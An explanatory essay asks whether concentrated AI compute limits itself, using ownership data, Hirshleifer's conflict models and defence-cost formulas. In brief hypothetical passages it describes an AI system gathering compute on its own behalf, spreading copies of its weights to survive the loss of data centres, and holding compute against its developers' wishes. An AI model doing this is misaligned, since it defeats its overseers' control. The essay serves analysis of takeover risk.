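# Does the concentration of AI compute and capability limit itself?

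## What it would mean for concentration to limit itself

Modern AI runs on specialised chips. A developer needs tens of thousands of them to train a leading model, more to serve it to customers, and data centres to house, cool and power them. Researchers call this hardware compute. A handful of companies own most of the world's supply, and four of them expect to spend more than $700 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026.

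Whether a concentration of AI compute and capability tends to grow or shrink is an open question in AI governance, the field that studies how societies should manage AI. Much of the worry in that field is about a single actor (a company, a government, perhaps an AI system acting on its own behalf) gathering so much compute and capability that nobody could check it. But an actor with more also has more to lose and must guard it. If guarding it becomes expensive fast enough, growth might stop on its own.

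Here, an actor's holding means all the compute, capital, data, capability and model weights it controls. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Concentration is the share of a total that one actor or a few hold. It is self-limiting when growth in an actor's share itself sets off forces that slow, stop or reverse that growth, and self-reinforcing when growth in the share makes further growth easier. A leader that loses its lead to a rival's lucky discovery is not an example of self-limitation, because its size did not cause the loss.

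### The claim and its rival

A company with a quarter of the world's AI compute probably has some of the best models, so a spy who can rob only one company will pick this one. It has more sites, staff and suppliers than its competitors and must watch them all, because an attacker needs only one way in. Its defence cost is what it spends or gives up to keep others from stealing, copying, damaging or seizing its holding. Its enforcement cost is what it spends or gives up to make outsiders respect its claims and to make its own staff and machines carry out its orders. Size also provokes opposition. Competitors that would ignore a firm with 2% of a market will lobby, litigate and pool their resources against one with 40%, and foreign governments start to see it as a threat.

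The strongest form of the claim is that these burdens together rise faster than the returns from owning more. At some size, the next data centre would cost more to protect, physically and politically, than it earns. The owner would then stop pulling ahead of everyone else well before it owned nearly everything.

The rival claim is that size helps a holder of compute both protect itself and keep growing. Much security work is a one-off expense, so a company that has hardened its software can install it on a million chips almost as cheaply as on ten thousand. A company can spend the revenue from a better model on more compute, then use that compute to train a better model still. A large buyer can reserve scarce parts years ahead, and a holder with the best AI can use it for defence.

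Both could be right at different sizes. Protection might get cheaper per chip up to some point and more expensive beyond it, so a leader would move quickly through the middle of the range and stall near the top. Whether and where that happens depends on how fast costs rise relative to returns, and at what size one overtakes the other.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, poses the question as whether an early lead in advanced AI tends to be self-limiting or self-reinforcing. He considers competition between economic blocs over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task humans can. In the self-limiting accounts he describes, rivals invest, imitate and reallocate resources until the lead is gone, and only the speed of catching up is in doubt. In the self-reinforcing accounts, AI differs from earlier general-purpose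 technologies, and a leader can entrench itself permanently.

The best-known idea on the side of entrenchment is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, his 2014 term for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination". Sceptics reply that diffusion (the spread of a capability from whoever had it first), imitation, mobile capital and the limits of large organisations erode such leads. Sytsma adds a term between the two positions, decisive economic advantage, for a regime in which economic feedback keeps widening a temporary lead until no policy within the follower's reach can restore the balance in time. He calls this a capacity for dominance, which its holder may or may not intend to use. His list of the sceptics' forces omits the cost of guarding a lead. If that cost grows quickly with size, the sceptics have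 a further argument, one that would hold even where imitation fails.

### Four things that can happen to a lead

People who say that concentration limits itself can have quite different futures in mind. The table shows four ways a leader's advantage over a single rival could develop, where *t* is the number of years. In each case, the leader starts with twice the rival's compute, or 67% of the total. The rates are invented and serve only to show how the cases differ.

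| What the lead does | Leader's compute as a multiple of the rival's | Share after 5 years | After 10 | After 20 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishes | 1 + 0.8^t | 57% | 53% | 50% | 50% |
| Settles at a finite size | 4 − 2 × 0.8^t | 77% | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| Grows slowly | 2 + 0.2t | 75% | 80% | 86% | nears 100% |
| Compounds without bound | 2 × 1.2^t | 83% | 93% | 99% | nears 100% |

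After five years, the lead that settles is larger than the lead that grows slowly, and after ten years the two are one percentage point apart. A few years of ownership data therefore cannot show whether a lead will level off or keep growing slowly. The difference appears only later, and by then it is very large. The slow lead eventually reaches 90% of the total, but it takes 35 years, compared with about eight for the compounding lead.

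The slow lead meets the definition of self-limiting if its size is what slows it, even though it ends in the same place as the runaway one. The slowdown is reassuring only because it gives rivals and governments more time to act. Sytsma calls shrinking gaps convergence and widening gaps divergence, so a lead that settles at four to one would look like divergence for most of its history.

A second confusion is between size and share. The world's total AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, reports in *AI data centers* that the record for compute in a single data centre has also doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site therefore keeps growing rapidly while its share of the world's compute hardly changes. An owner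 whose compute only doubled each year would have a shrinking share.

A limit on a leader's absolute size need not limit its share of the total. Suppose defence costs stop a leader at 10 million chips. If its rivals keep growing, its share falls every year. But the same costs may also stop the rivals, and at a smaller size, because they have less money for security. If three rivals stall at a million chips each, the leader keeps 77% of the total indefinitely, even though all four have hit a limit.

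A ceiling on an actor's share is reassuring only if growth stops before the actor can dominate the rest, and nobody knows where that point lies. Bostrom's definition sets it by what the lead makes possible, which doesn't give a percentage. An actor that stops at 90% of the world's compute has limited itself in the strict sense, but it has nine times as much as everyone else combined. At 75% it would have three times as much, and at 60% one and a half times. An actor close to 100% also grows more slowly simply because little remains to take, and this would happen even if protection required no resources.

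### Who holds, and what they hold

The state uses police, courts and armies to protect a firm's ownership of its data centres, largely at public expense. It can also tax the firm, break it up or commandeer its machines, so how large a firm can grow may depend more on politics than on security budgets. A state has no higher authority to appeal to, so it must pay for its own defence against rivals that may resort to sabotage or war. But it can raise taxes to do so, and its power over the firms on its territory gives it command of compute it does not own.

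An AI system owns nothing in law, so its holding would consist of what it controls, such as machines, accounts and copies of its own weights. If copies ran elsewhere, it could survive the loss of any one data centre, which removes one of the risks that firms and states face. However, those copies might not cooperate with it. All the ownership figures below concern firms, and an AI system with a large share of the world's compute is still hypothetical.

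The kind of asset an actor holds matters as much. Economists call chips rival goods because one user's use of a chip excludes everyone else's. An enemy can seize chips, bomb them or cut their power. By contrast, a thief can copy weights and ideas while the owner keeps them. The owner may never notice, and a raid cannot undo the copying. A developer can also copy part of a model's ability without a break-in, by training another model on its outputs. This is called distillation, and an ordinary customer account may be enough to do it.

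Stealing chips and copying a model therefore affect concentration differently. Suppose a leader owns 5 million of the world's 20 million chips. If someone takes a million of them, the leader's share drops from 25% to 20% and the thief gains what the leader lost. If someone copies its best model instead, the leader keeps the model and its 25% of the chips. It is no longer the only one with that capability, but a thief with a million chips can run only about a fifth as many copies of the model as the leader can. Leakage narrows the gap in model quality far more than the gap in how many copies each actor can run.

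A company can also lose its lead in one respect and keep it in another. IEEE ComSoc's *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* reports that in 2021 only Google had all three of custom chips, power and models, and that by mid-2026 Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI had each closed the gap. But Google still owned more compute than any other company at Epoch AI's last count.

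### Who owns AI compute now

Epoch AI calculates that five US hyperscalers, companies with very large data-centre businesses, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The five are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Compute is measured in H100-equivalents, which express a chip's peak speed as a multiple of that of Nvidia's H100 processor. Chipmakers had shipped about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) lists Google as owning about 5 million, nearly 4 million of them in TPUs, chips that Google designs itself. The figures here for the other four companies are rounded from Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026).

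| Owner, end of 2025 | Millions of H100-equivalents | Share of about 20 million | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11.25% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5% | 25 |
| Total | 14.25 | 71% | 1,239 |

The last column gives the Herfindahl index, a standard measure of concentration calculated by squaring each owner's percentage share and adding up the squares. A single owner would score 100² = 10,000, and ten equal owners would score 10 × 10² = 1,000. The five companies contribute about 1,240 points. If none of the remaining owners is larger than Oracle, they can add at most another 140 or so. The total would then be between 1,240 and 1,380, about the same as for seven or eight equal owners.

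Squaring the shares gives the largest owner most of the weight. If Google doubled its share to 50% and the other four shrank in proportion, the five would score about 2,770. The five held 63% in early 2024, which would have scored about 975 if they had divided it in the same proportions as now. Ownership therefore became more concentrated through 2024 and 2025.

In 2026 the signs are more mixed. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter to 25 October, up 110% on the year. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) attributes $60.1 billion of this to hyperscalers, up 71%, and $47.5 billion to other buyers, up 195%. Those growth rates imply that the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's data-centre sales fell from about 69% to 56% in a year. In the latest quarter, however, *Squeezing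 Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that the other buyers' share slipped from a peak of 45.3% to 44.1% as Nvidia tightened the financing it offers them. Many of these buyers are "neoclouds", young companies that rent out AI chips. ServerNews' *Квартальный объём мирового рынка облачных инфраструктур вырос в полтора раза* (2026), a Russian-language report on the cloud market, also finds that neoclouds are eroding the position of the established providers.

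Nvidia's sales exclude the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. If hyperscalers take 56% of new Nvidia chips and all of the in-house ones, and revenue is a fair guide to compute, in-house chips must make up about a third of new compute for the hyperscalers' overall share to stay at 71%. Google's TPUs made up roughly a fifth of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and Amazon's chips add some more, so the five companies' share was probably flat or falling slightly by the autumn of 2026. This is an inference from sales, and the next count of who owns the chips could overturn it.

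The figures also depend on how compute is measured. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2026, while peak computing speed grew only 2.6-fold. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian account of the same data, gives Nvidia's Blackwell generation about 73% of the world's capacity to run agents and 50% of its peak computing speed. An owner whose chips are mainly Blackwell therefore has a larger share of the capacity to run agents than the table suggests.

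### Owners, users and states

The company that owns compute may not be the one using it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company that rents them out, and OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, own very little of the compute they use. Google's total includes chips used by its cloud customers and advertising systems as well as by Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory.

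Compute is spread much more evenly when measured by who uses it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The estimate for DeepMind ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so DeepMind may have been using more than OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI uses 10% to 15% of all compute in operation, and that the five together probably use less than half.

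The trend among users is towards concentration, though. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute between them and keep growing a third faster than the total. They double their share in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that they can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips, so their growth slows sharply for a reason unrelated to defence costs.

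Compute can also move from one company's use to another's without being sold. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents owned by its competitor xAI, now part of SpaceX. Developers have also begun to buy their own compute, and *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) describes them as turning into hyperscalers.

Capital spending, the money spent on buildings and equipment, gives some idea of future shares. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists the companies' own forecasts for 2026 as of late October. Amazon expected to spend $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. The total was $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. New spending is more evenly spread than existing compute. Amazon's cloud division spent $51.1 billion in the third quarter and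 Google as a whole spent $51.4 billion, although Google started the year with twice Amazon's stock of AI compute.

Even so, the four companies' combined free cash flow (operating cash left after capital spending) fell to $62 billion over the past twelve months, from $209 billion a year earlier, and in the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Amazon's free cash flow went from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. If growth slows in 2027, the cause is more likely to be the cost of chips and buildings than the cost of guarding them.

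The gap in compute is far wider between states than between firms. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, which was less than any one of the top US hyperscalers owned, and their share had been falling. The figure excludes smuggled chips and compute that Chinese firms rent abroad. One estimate is that more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in 2024, but closing the gap would take millions. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that capital spending in 2026 will be $764 billion for the five US hyperscalers and $102 billion for China's largest technology companies. That is a ratio of seven or eight to one, about half the ratio between the compute the two groups already own.

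Individual sites are small next to any of these totals. Anthropic's main campus, which Amazon built in Indiana, held around 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 2.5% of all the AI compute sold by then. SpaceX aims to bring its Colossus 2 site in Memphis to about 1.4 million. A single raid or power failure could knock out a large part of the compute a particular developer uses, but only a small fraction of the world's.

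The supply of AI chips is more concentrated than their ownership. Chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei make up the vast majority of dedicated AI computing power in Epoch AI's estimates. Nvidia has also been reserving supplies in advance. Tom's Hardware reports that its supply and capacity commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter and to $390 billion in the next, and Nvidia attributes the latest increase mainly to multi-year agreements for memory. Apart from Huawei's, nearly all the leading designs pass through what *The State of the AI Market in Wartime* (Heffernan, 2026) calls a small number of factories and packaging lines at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Those factories depend on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and which only the Dutch company ASML sells. The Herfindahl index for owners doesn't measure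 this dependence on shared suppliers. It counts Google and Microsoft as separate owners, even though a stoppage at TSMC would halt the growth of both companies' computing power.

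## Why the weaker side may fight harder: economic models of conflict

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in *The Paradox of Power* (1991) that poorer combatants often gain ground on richer ones, because it is rational for them to put a larger share of their resources into the conflict. A leader with nine times its rival's resources could outspend that rival on everything and still lose some of its lead. If the same holds for AI, a growing lead would attract attacks that shrink it.

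In this literature, fighting means anything an actor spends to take what others have or to keep what it has. Hirshleifer's *The Dark Side of the Force* includes lawsuits, strikes and the sabotage of one firm by another. For a holder of AI compute, fighting would include spending on hackers and lobbyists as well as guards, so the defence cost and much of the enforcement cost count as fighting.

### How the model works

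Two sides start with resources R₁ and R₂. Each divides its resources between production, E, and fighting, F. In the simplest case their joint income is I = E₁ + E₂. All of it goes into a common pool, and side 1's share of the pool is

p₁ = F₁^m / (F₁^m + F₂^m)

Economists call this a contest success function. It turns two sides' spending on conflict into each side's share of the prize, or its chance of winning the whole prize. The number m is the decisiveness of the conflict. A side that spends twice as much as its opponent gets 67% of the prize if m is 1, 80% if m is 2 and 94% if m is 4. *Economics of Conflict*, a survey of the field by Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), explains that m can also be read as a measure of noise. When m is low, luck matters a lot and extra spending has little effect.

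Suppose side 1 moves one unit of resources from production to fighting. Its share rises by m × p₁ × p₂ / F₁, and it gains that fraction of the pool. But the pool is now one unit smaller, which costs side 1 only p₁, because the other side would have taken the rest of that unit. Side 1 does best to keep moving resources until the gain equals the cost. The same reasoning applies to side 2, which gives

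F₁ = m × p₂ × I and F₂ = m × p₁ × I

Dividing one equation by the other gives F₁/F₂ = p₂/p₁. The contest success function also requires p₁/p₂ = (F₁/F₂)^m. Both can be true only if F₁ = F₂, so the two sides devote the same amount to fighting, m/(m + 1) times the average of their resources, and split the pool equally.

A side's wealth doesn't affect this trade-off between production and fighting. A unit of production adds the same amount to the pool whichever side supplies it, and a unit of fighting wins the same amount for either side. Both sides therefore put the same amount into fighting, which is a larger fraction of the poorer side's resources.

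With resources of 200 and 100 and m = 1, each side puts 75 into fighting, which is 37.5% of the richer side's resources and 75% of the poorer side's. They have 125 and 25 left for production, which makes a pool of 150, and each receives 75, so the richer side loses its two-to-one lead. If neither side had fought and each had kept its own product, they would have had 200 and 100. The conflict therefore leaves the richer side 125 worse off and the poorer side 25 worse off. The poorer side gains only in relative terms, but concentration depends on relative size.

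### How decisive a conflict has to be before the leader gains

Under the formula, each side would spend 250 on fighting when resources are split 900 to 100, but the poorer side has only 100. According to Garfinkel and Skaperdas, an equal split requires the poorer side to have more than m/(m + 2) of the richer side's resources, or one third when m = 1. Below that threshold, the poorer side puts everything into fighting and produces nothing, and the richer side chooses the best response to that.

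| Decisiveness (m) | Richer side spends on fighting | Joint income | Richer side's income | Poorer side's income | Ratio of incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 216 | 684 | 468 | 216 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 2 | 224 | 676 | 564 | 112 | 5.0 to 1 |
| 3 | 208 | 692 | 623 | 69 | 9.0 to 1 |
| 4 | 192 | 708 | 660 | 48 | 13.7 to 1 |

When m is 1, the poorer side more than doubles its resources by taking from what the other side produces. When m is 4, the poorer side loses more than half its resources, and the gap between the sides widens by about half. The two effects balance when m is almost exactly 3.

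In this simple version of the model, 3 is also the lowest value of m at which the richer side can avoid losing ground, however large its initial lead. Above 3, the same kind of conflict can limit a small lead and reinforce a large one. With m = 4, for example, a lead of less than about 2.2 to 1 shrinks, while a lead of 9 to 1 grows until it reaches about 235 to 1, when too little is left to take for the richer side to keep gaining.

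Most published models assume a value of m well below this threshold. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2026) note in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* that economists typically set m at 1 or less, and that this guarantees an equilibrium in which neither side needs to randomise. The assumption makes the mathematics easier, but it also means that the models assume from the start that conflict favours the poorer side, so their finding that leads shrink is weak evidence that real leads would.

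A leader may also fight more effectively. Skaperdas and Vaidya include a parameter for one side's built-in edge, such as better technology or favourable terrain. Suppose each unit the richer side spends on fighting counts for as much as four of its opponent's. With resources of 200 and 100 and m = 1, the richer side now spends 50 on fighting and the poorer side spends all of its 100. They end up with 100 and 50, so the lead stays at two to one. A holder that used its better AI for defence might have an edge like this, but the edge would need to be large, because at three to one the lead would still shrink to 1.7 to 1.

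Being better at production has the opposite effect. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that a side's share can fall as its productivity rises, because it gives up more output for each unit it diverts to fighting. Suppose both sides have 100 units of resources, m is 1, and side 1 produces four times as much per unit. Side 1 puts 42 units into fighting and side 2 puts in 83, so side 2 gets two thirds of the combined output, most of which side 1 produced. A company that earns more from each chip than its rivals also gives up more when it assigns chips or engineers to security.

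The equal split depends on the two sides' production being interchangeable. *The Paradox of Power* (Heley, 2022), which implements Hirshleifer's model in code, gives the general form, I = A(E₁^(1/s) + E₂^(1/s))^s, where A is overall productivity and s rises as the two sides' work becomes more complementary, for example through trade. When s is above 1, an extra unit of the poorer side's scarce output is worth more, so that side gives up more by fighting and devotes fewer resources to it than the richer side. The gap may then narrow without closing, which Hirshleifer called the weak form of the paradox.

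### What people did in the laboratory

Seven years later, Hirshleifer and two colleagues tested the model in 24 experiments with 279 subjects (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith 1998, *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*). They first examined whether people would each choose the best reply to the other, as the model assumes (a Nash equilibrium), or would hold back from fighting so that the group earned more. They also compared subjects who kept the same partner throughout with subjects who met a new one each round.

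Behaviour was much closer to the Nash equilibrium than to full cooperation. It drifted somewhat towards cooperation, more so among fixed partners and in the sixteenth round, and the three economists thought subjects might be learning to trust each other. AI developers and governments face the same few opponents year after year, so the fixed-partner sessions are the closer analogy. *The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict* (Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam, 2019) describes the 1998 experiment as support for the paradox.

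Baik and his colleagues ran a contest in which players in groups of three competed for a prize of 180 tokens in each of 25 rounds. The best strategy for a player indifferent to risk was to bid 40, whatever the budget. Players with 90 tokens a round bid 46 on average, those with 180 bid 70, and those with 540 bid 46. The drop in bids among the richest players suggests that winning matters less to the rich, which would give a poorer side a further reason to fight harder. However, everyone in a session had the same budget, so rich players never competed against poor ones.

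Other experiments found behaviour that fits the model less well. In *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*, Clarke and Sopher (2017) gave subjects different endowments and let them bargain under threat of a winner-take-all conflict. Most spent more than was optimal on preparing for the conflict, and many compromised even when fighting would have earned them more. *Lords and Vassals*, by Akerlof, Li and Yeo, used a different game, designed to study patronage. Power became concentrated among a few subjects, and others accepted handouts from them instead of competing with them. Hirshleifer's model doesn't let a rich side pay off its opponents, which may be cheaper than defence.

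In these experiments, people who had to choose between producing and fighting under known rules behaved roughly as the theory predicts. The experimenters set the contest success function, so the results can't show which function describes a real conflict.

### Ratios, differences and massed force

The formula above depends only on the ratio of the two sides' spending, so 20 against 10 gives the same result as 2,000 against 1,000. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, had already criticised this form because a side that spends nothing loses everything to an opponent that spends any amount. If neither side were armed, either could take the whole prize with a single weapon, so peace can never be an equilibrium. Surrender can't be one either. Yet countries live in peace, and some surrender without losing everything.

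He proposed an alternative based on the difference in spending:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(k(F₂ − F₁)))

Here k takes the place of m, and a side that spends nothing still keeps something. In one of his examples, k is 0.04 and both sides value the prize at 100. Neither gains by arming, so each gets half. In another, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first spends about 66, while the second spends nothing and keeps 6.7% of the prize. Under the ratio form, the less motivated side would have kept fighting.

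Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit a uniform battlefield, where both sides have full information and their weapons never lose effectiveness. He thought the difference form was more suitable where the loser has refuges, information is poor and the victor gets tired or distracted. Under the difference form, an extra unit of force is worth most when the two sides are almost equal. He cited T. N. Dupuy's study of combat between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, in which the curves were steepest when the sides were close to equal.

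The choice between the two forms matters for concentration because under the difference form the absolute size of the holdings affects the result. When the production model uses the difference form with k = 0.04, two sides that hold 90 and 10 end with incomes in a ratio of about 1.7 to 1, while two sides that hold 900 and 100 end with a ratio of about 28 to 1. The ratio form with m = 1 gives 2.2 to 1 in both cases. The world's stock of AI compute is more than tripling every year. If conflict over it followed the difference form with a fixed k, a lead that was self-limiting at today's scale could become self-reinforcing within a few years, even if the leader's share stayed the same.

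Military theory has an older explanation of why larger forces have an advantage. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for battles in which every soldier on one side can fire at any soldier on the other. Each side then loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the size of the opposing force. A force's strength is therefore the effectiveness of each soldier times the square of the number of soldiers, a result known as Lanchester's square law. If 1,000 soldiers meet 500 of equal quality and fight to the end, the larger force wins with √(1,000² − 500²) ≈ 866 survivors, having lost only 134. The smaller force would match the larger only if each of its soldiers were four times as effective.

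Under the law, a side also does better if it can fight its enemies one at a time. A force of 1,000 that fights two groups of 500 in turn will beat both and have about 707 soldiers left, even though the two sides started with equal numbers. A large holder facing several small rivals that don't coordinate would have a similar advantage if the conflict allowed it to concentrate its effort.

In Lanchester's equations the stronger side always wins, and Hirshleifer treats them as the case in which m is infinite, so the square in the law does not mean that m is 2. The law no longer holds when soldiers can only fight one against one, as in a narrow pass. Strength then rises in proportion to numbers, and massing brings no extra advantage.

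### The assumptions that favour the weaker side

In Hirshleifer's model, the two sides fight over everything that either produces. If m = 1 and the sides are fairly equal, they would put half of all their resources into fighting. No AI company spends close to half its resources on attacking competitors and defending itself, mainly because courts and police protect most of what it owns.

Suppose instead that only a tenth of each side's output can be captured. With resources of 900 and 100 and m = 1, each side spends 25 on fighting. They end with 835 and 115, so the larger side's advantage falls only from 9:1 to 7.3:1. The paradox is therefore much weaker between firms under a working legal system than between states. An AI system that held compute against its developers' wishes would be at the other extreme, because it could lose all of that compute.

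The model also assumes that one side loses whatever the other captures. This is true of seized chips, but when someone copies or distils an AI model, the victim still has the model and loses only exclusive use of it and perhaps some customers.

The weaker side must also be able to fight. In the 900-against-100 example with m = 1, it puts all its resources into fighting and lives on what it captures. A company that did this would have no product, and its investors would probably leave before it had captured anything. If the weaker side can spend no more than half its resources on fighting, the final ratio is 3.5 to 1 instead of 2.2 to 1. Some kinds of attack also have a minimum price, such as the price of hiring a skilled hacking team, and a rival that can pay only a small fraction of it gets none of the benefit.

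The basic model assumes that every contender survives, however little it has left. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer 1995) drops this assumption and concludes that a balance among armed contenders lasts only if decisiveness is low enough and every contender's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. In the example with m = 4, the poorer side ends with 48. If it needs 60 to keep operating, it disappears and the leader has everything. For AI developers the minimum is high and rising, because a company that cannot pay for the next generation of models may lose its customers.

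The model covers a single round. If each side's income becomes its resources for another round, small differences in decisiveness have large effects. With m = 1, a lead of nine to one falls to 2.2 to 1 after one round and disappears in the second, by which time combined income has dropped from a possible 1,000 to 342. With m = 4, the same lead grows to 13.7 to 1, then 21 to 1, then 30 to 1, though a lead of two to one would still disappear within four rounds at that value of m.

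Repetition also lets the players look ahead, and a side that is far behind may decide that catching up isn't worth the effort. Economists call this the discouragement effect. *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025), a working paper on political power within nations, models players who accumulate power over generations and use it to win conflicts. Closely matched players push each other to keep accumulating, while those far behind lose the incentive to catch up. In the model, equality can last in a small society but becomes unstable beyond a certain population, after which power ends up with a few.

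Papazyan uses Hirshleifer's difference form and assumes that the faster a player builds up power, the more resources each unit of power takes. Under those assumptions, the weak stop trying, whereas in the 1991 model they fight harder. Papazyan's model also has a more equal outcome when there are few players. There may be few enough leading AI developers for that outcome to apply, but only to those close to the front.

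### Which value fits conflicts over AI

Nobody has measured the decisiveness of any conflict over AI. Garfinkel and Skaperdas wrote in 2007 that they knew of no empirical estimates of contest success functions for any kind of conflict. The values below are therefore guesses based on how each kind of attack works.

Theft of model weights probably has a low m at most levels of security. An attacker needs only one way in, so luck and single mistakes matter a lot, and doubling the security budget doesn't reliably halve the risk. A small state or a criminal group could then win far more than its share of spending would suggest. This may not hold at the highest levels of security, where a developer could be out of reach of all but the most capable states and weaker attackers would get nothing for their money.

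Sabotage of data centres may also help the weaker side, because a cheap attack on a power line can idle expensive machines. But sabotage destroys resources without transferring them, so the attacker has to do a lot of damage to catch up. If a leader has 900 units of resources and its rival has 100, the rival reduces the leader's 9-to-1 advantage only if each unit it spends destroys more than nine of the leader's. At 20 to 1, it would need to destroy more than 20. The leader increases its advantage if each unit it spends destroys just over a ninth of a unit of the rival's. Sabotage can therefore hold back a leader only while attacks remain very cheap relative to the damage they do and the leader doesn't respond in kind.

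Open war is where m is most likely to exceed 3. Forces can mass against a single target, and the winner may take chip factories and data centres along with territory. Only states could fight such a war, and Lanchester's model would not fit every state. A country with secure refuges, or with weapons that could survive a first attack, might keep enough power to deter a much richer enemy. Hirshleifer's difference form describes that situation better than a high m does.

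One holder may face all three kinds of conflict at once, with a different m in each. Thieves could narrow an American developer's lead while its government's military advantage over a poorer state grew.

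## Whether defence costs grow faster than the holding

A company that doubles its compute may need twice as much protection, three times as much, or hardly any more. Hirshleifer's models of conflict can't be used to tell which, because in them a large holding is no harder to guard per unit than a small one.

### The condition in a formula

Let K be the size of a holding, in units of, say, a billion dollars' worth of chips and buildings. It earns rK a year before any spending on defence, and defending it costs cK^b a year, where b is the defence exponent. The yearly profit is

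profit = rK − cK^b

Defence costs cK^(b−1) per unit held. This rises with the size of the holding if b is above 1, stays constant if b is 1, and falls if b is below 1.

Growth pays as long as the next unit earns more than it adds to the defence bill. It earns r and adds bcK^(b−1), so when b is above 1 the most profitable size is

K* = (r / bc)^(1/(b−1))

and profit reaches zero at (r/c)^(1/(b−1)). Take r = 0.20 and c = 0.01, so that a holding of one unit earns 0.20 and costs 0.01 to defend. With b = 1.5, the best size is about 178 units. The holding then earns 35.6, spends 23.7 on defence and keeps 11.9. At 400 units, defence takes all the earnings. A firm would stop at 178, but a state that wanted power more than profit might carry on to 400, or further if taxpayers covered the loss.

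With b = 0.8 there is no such limit. Defence costs 1% of the holding at K = 1, 0.5% at K = 32 and 0.25% at K = 1,024. The larger holder keeps more of what each unit earns, so the cost of defence helps it pull ahead.

An exponent only slightly above 1 makes almost no practical difference, as the table shows for the same r and c.

| Defence exponent (b) | Most profitable size | Size at which profit is zero | Defence as a share of earnings at the best size |
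|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4 trillion | 10 trillion | 91% |
| 1.2 | 1.3 million | 3.2 million | 83% |
| 1.5 | 178 | 400 | 67% |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 50% |

The last column equals 1/b whatever the values of r and c. This gives a simple test for real companies. If b is 2 or less, a firm that had stopped growing because of defence costs would be spending at least half its earnings on defence.

Sharing a cost curve pushes holders towards the same size only if b is above 1 and the limit is below the world total. If b is 1.5, the leader stops growing at 178 units. In a world of 1,000 units, others can then catch up, and there is room for five or six equal holders. In a world of 250 units, the leader stops with 71% of the total, so nobody can catch up. In a world of 100 units, one holder could own everything without reaching the limit.

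Below the limit, the curve gives smaller rivals only an advantage in bidding. If the leader has 90 units and a rival has 10, the next unit adds 0.14 to the leader's defence costs and 0.05 to the rival's. The leader can still outbid the rival if it earns about 0.30 on that unit and the rival earns 0.20. If b is below 1, the leader has the advantage in bidding.

The limit also moves when technology changes the price of protection. At b = 1.5, halving c quadruples the best size.

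### What raises and lowers the exponent

If a holder must guard every site, supplier and staff account separately, and each costs the same to guard, the total cost rises in proportion to their number and b is 1. But b can be higher, because a more valuable holding also attracts more effort from attackers. Suppose a holder has one entry point for every unit it owns, and attackers together spend in proportion to the value of the whole holding. They can aim everything at one entry point, so the holder must be able to withstand the full attack at each of them. A holding ten times as large then has ten times as many entry points, each needing ten times the protection, so b is 2.

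The risk from insiders also grows with the number of people who have access. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing in a given year, a company with 100 such people has a 1% chance of at least one thief, and a company with 10,000 has a 63% chance. To keep its risk as low as the smaller company's, the larger company must screen and monitor each person more strictly.

Growth may also attract a different kind of attacker. Criminals go after holdings of any size, but a foreign intelligence service may target only the largest. The cost of defence would then jump when the holding reached a certain size, and might grow slowly again once the holder had paid for the higher level of security.

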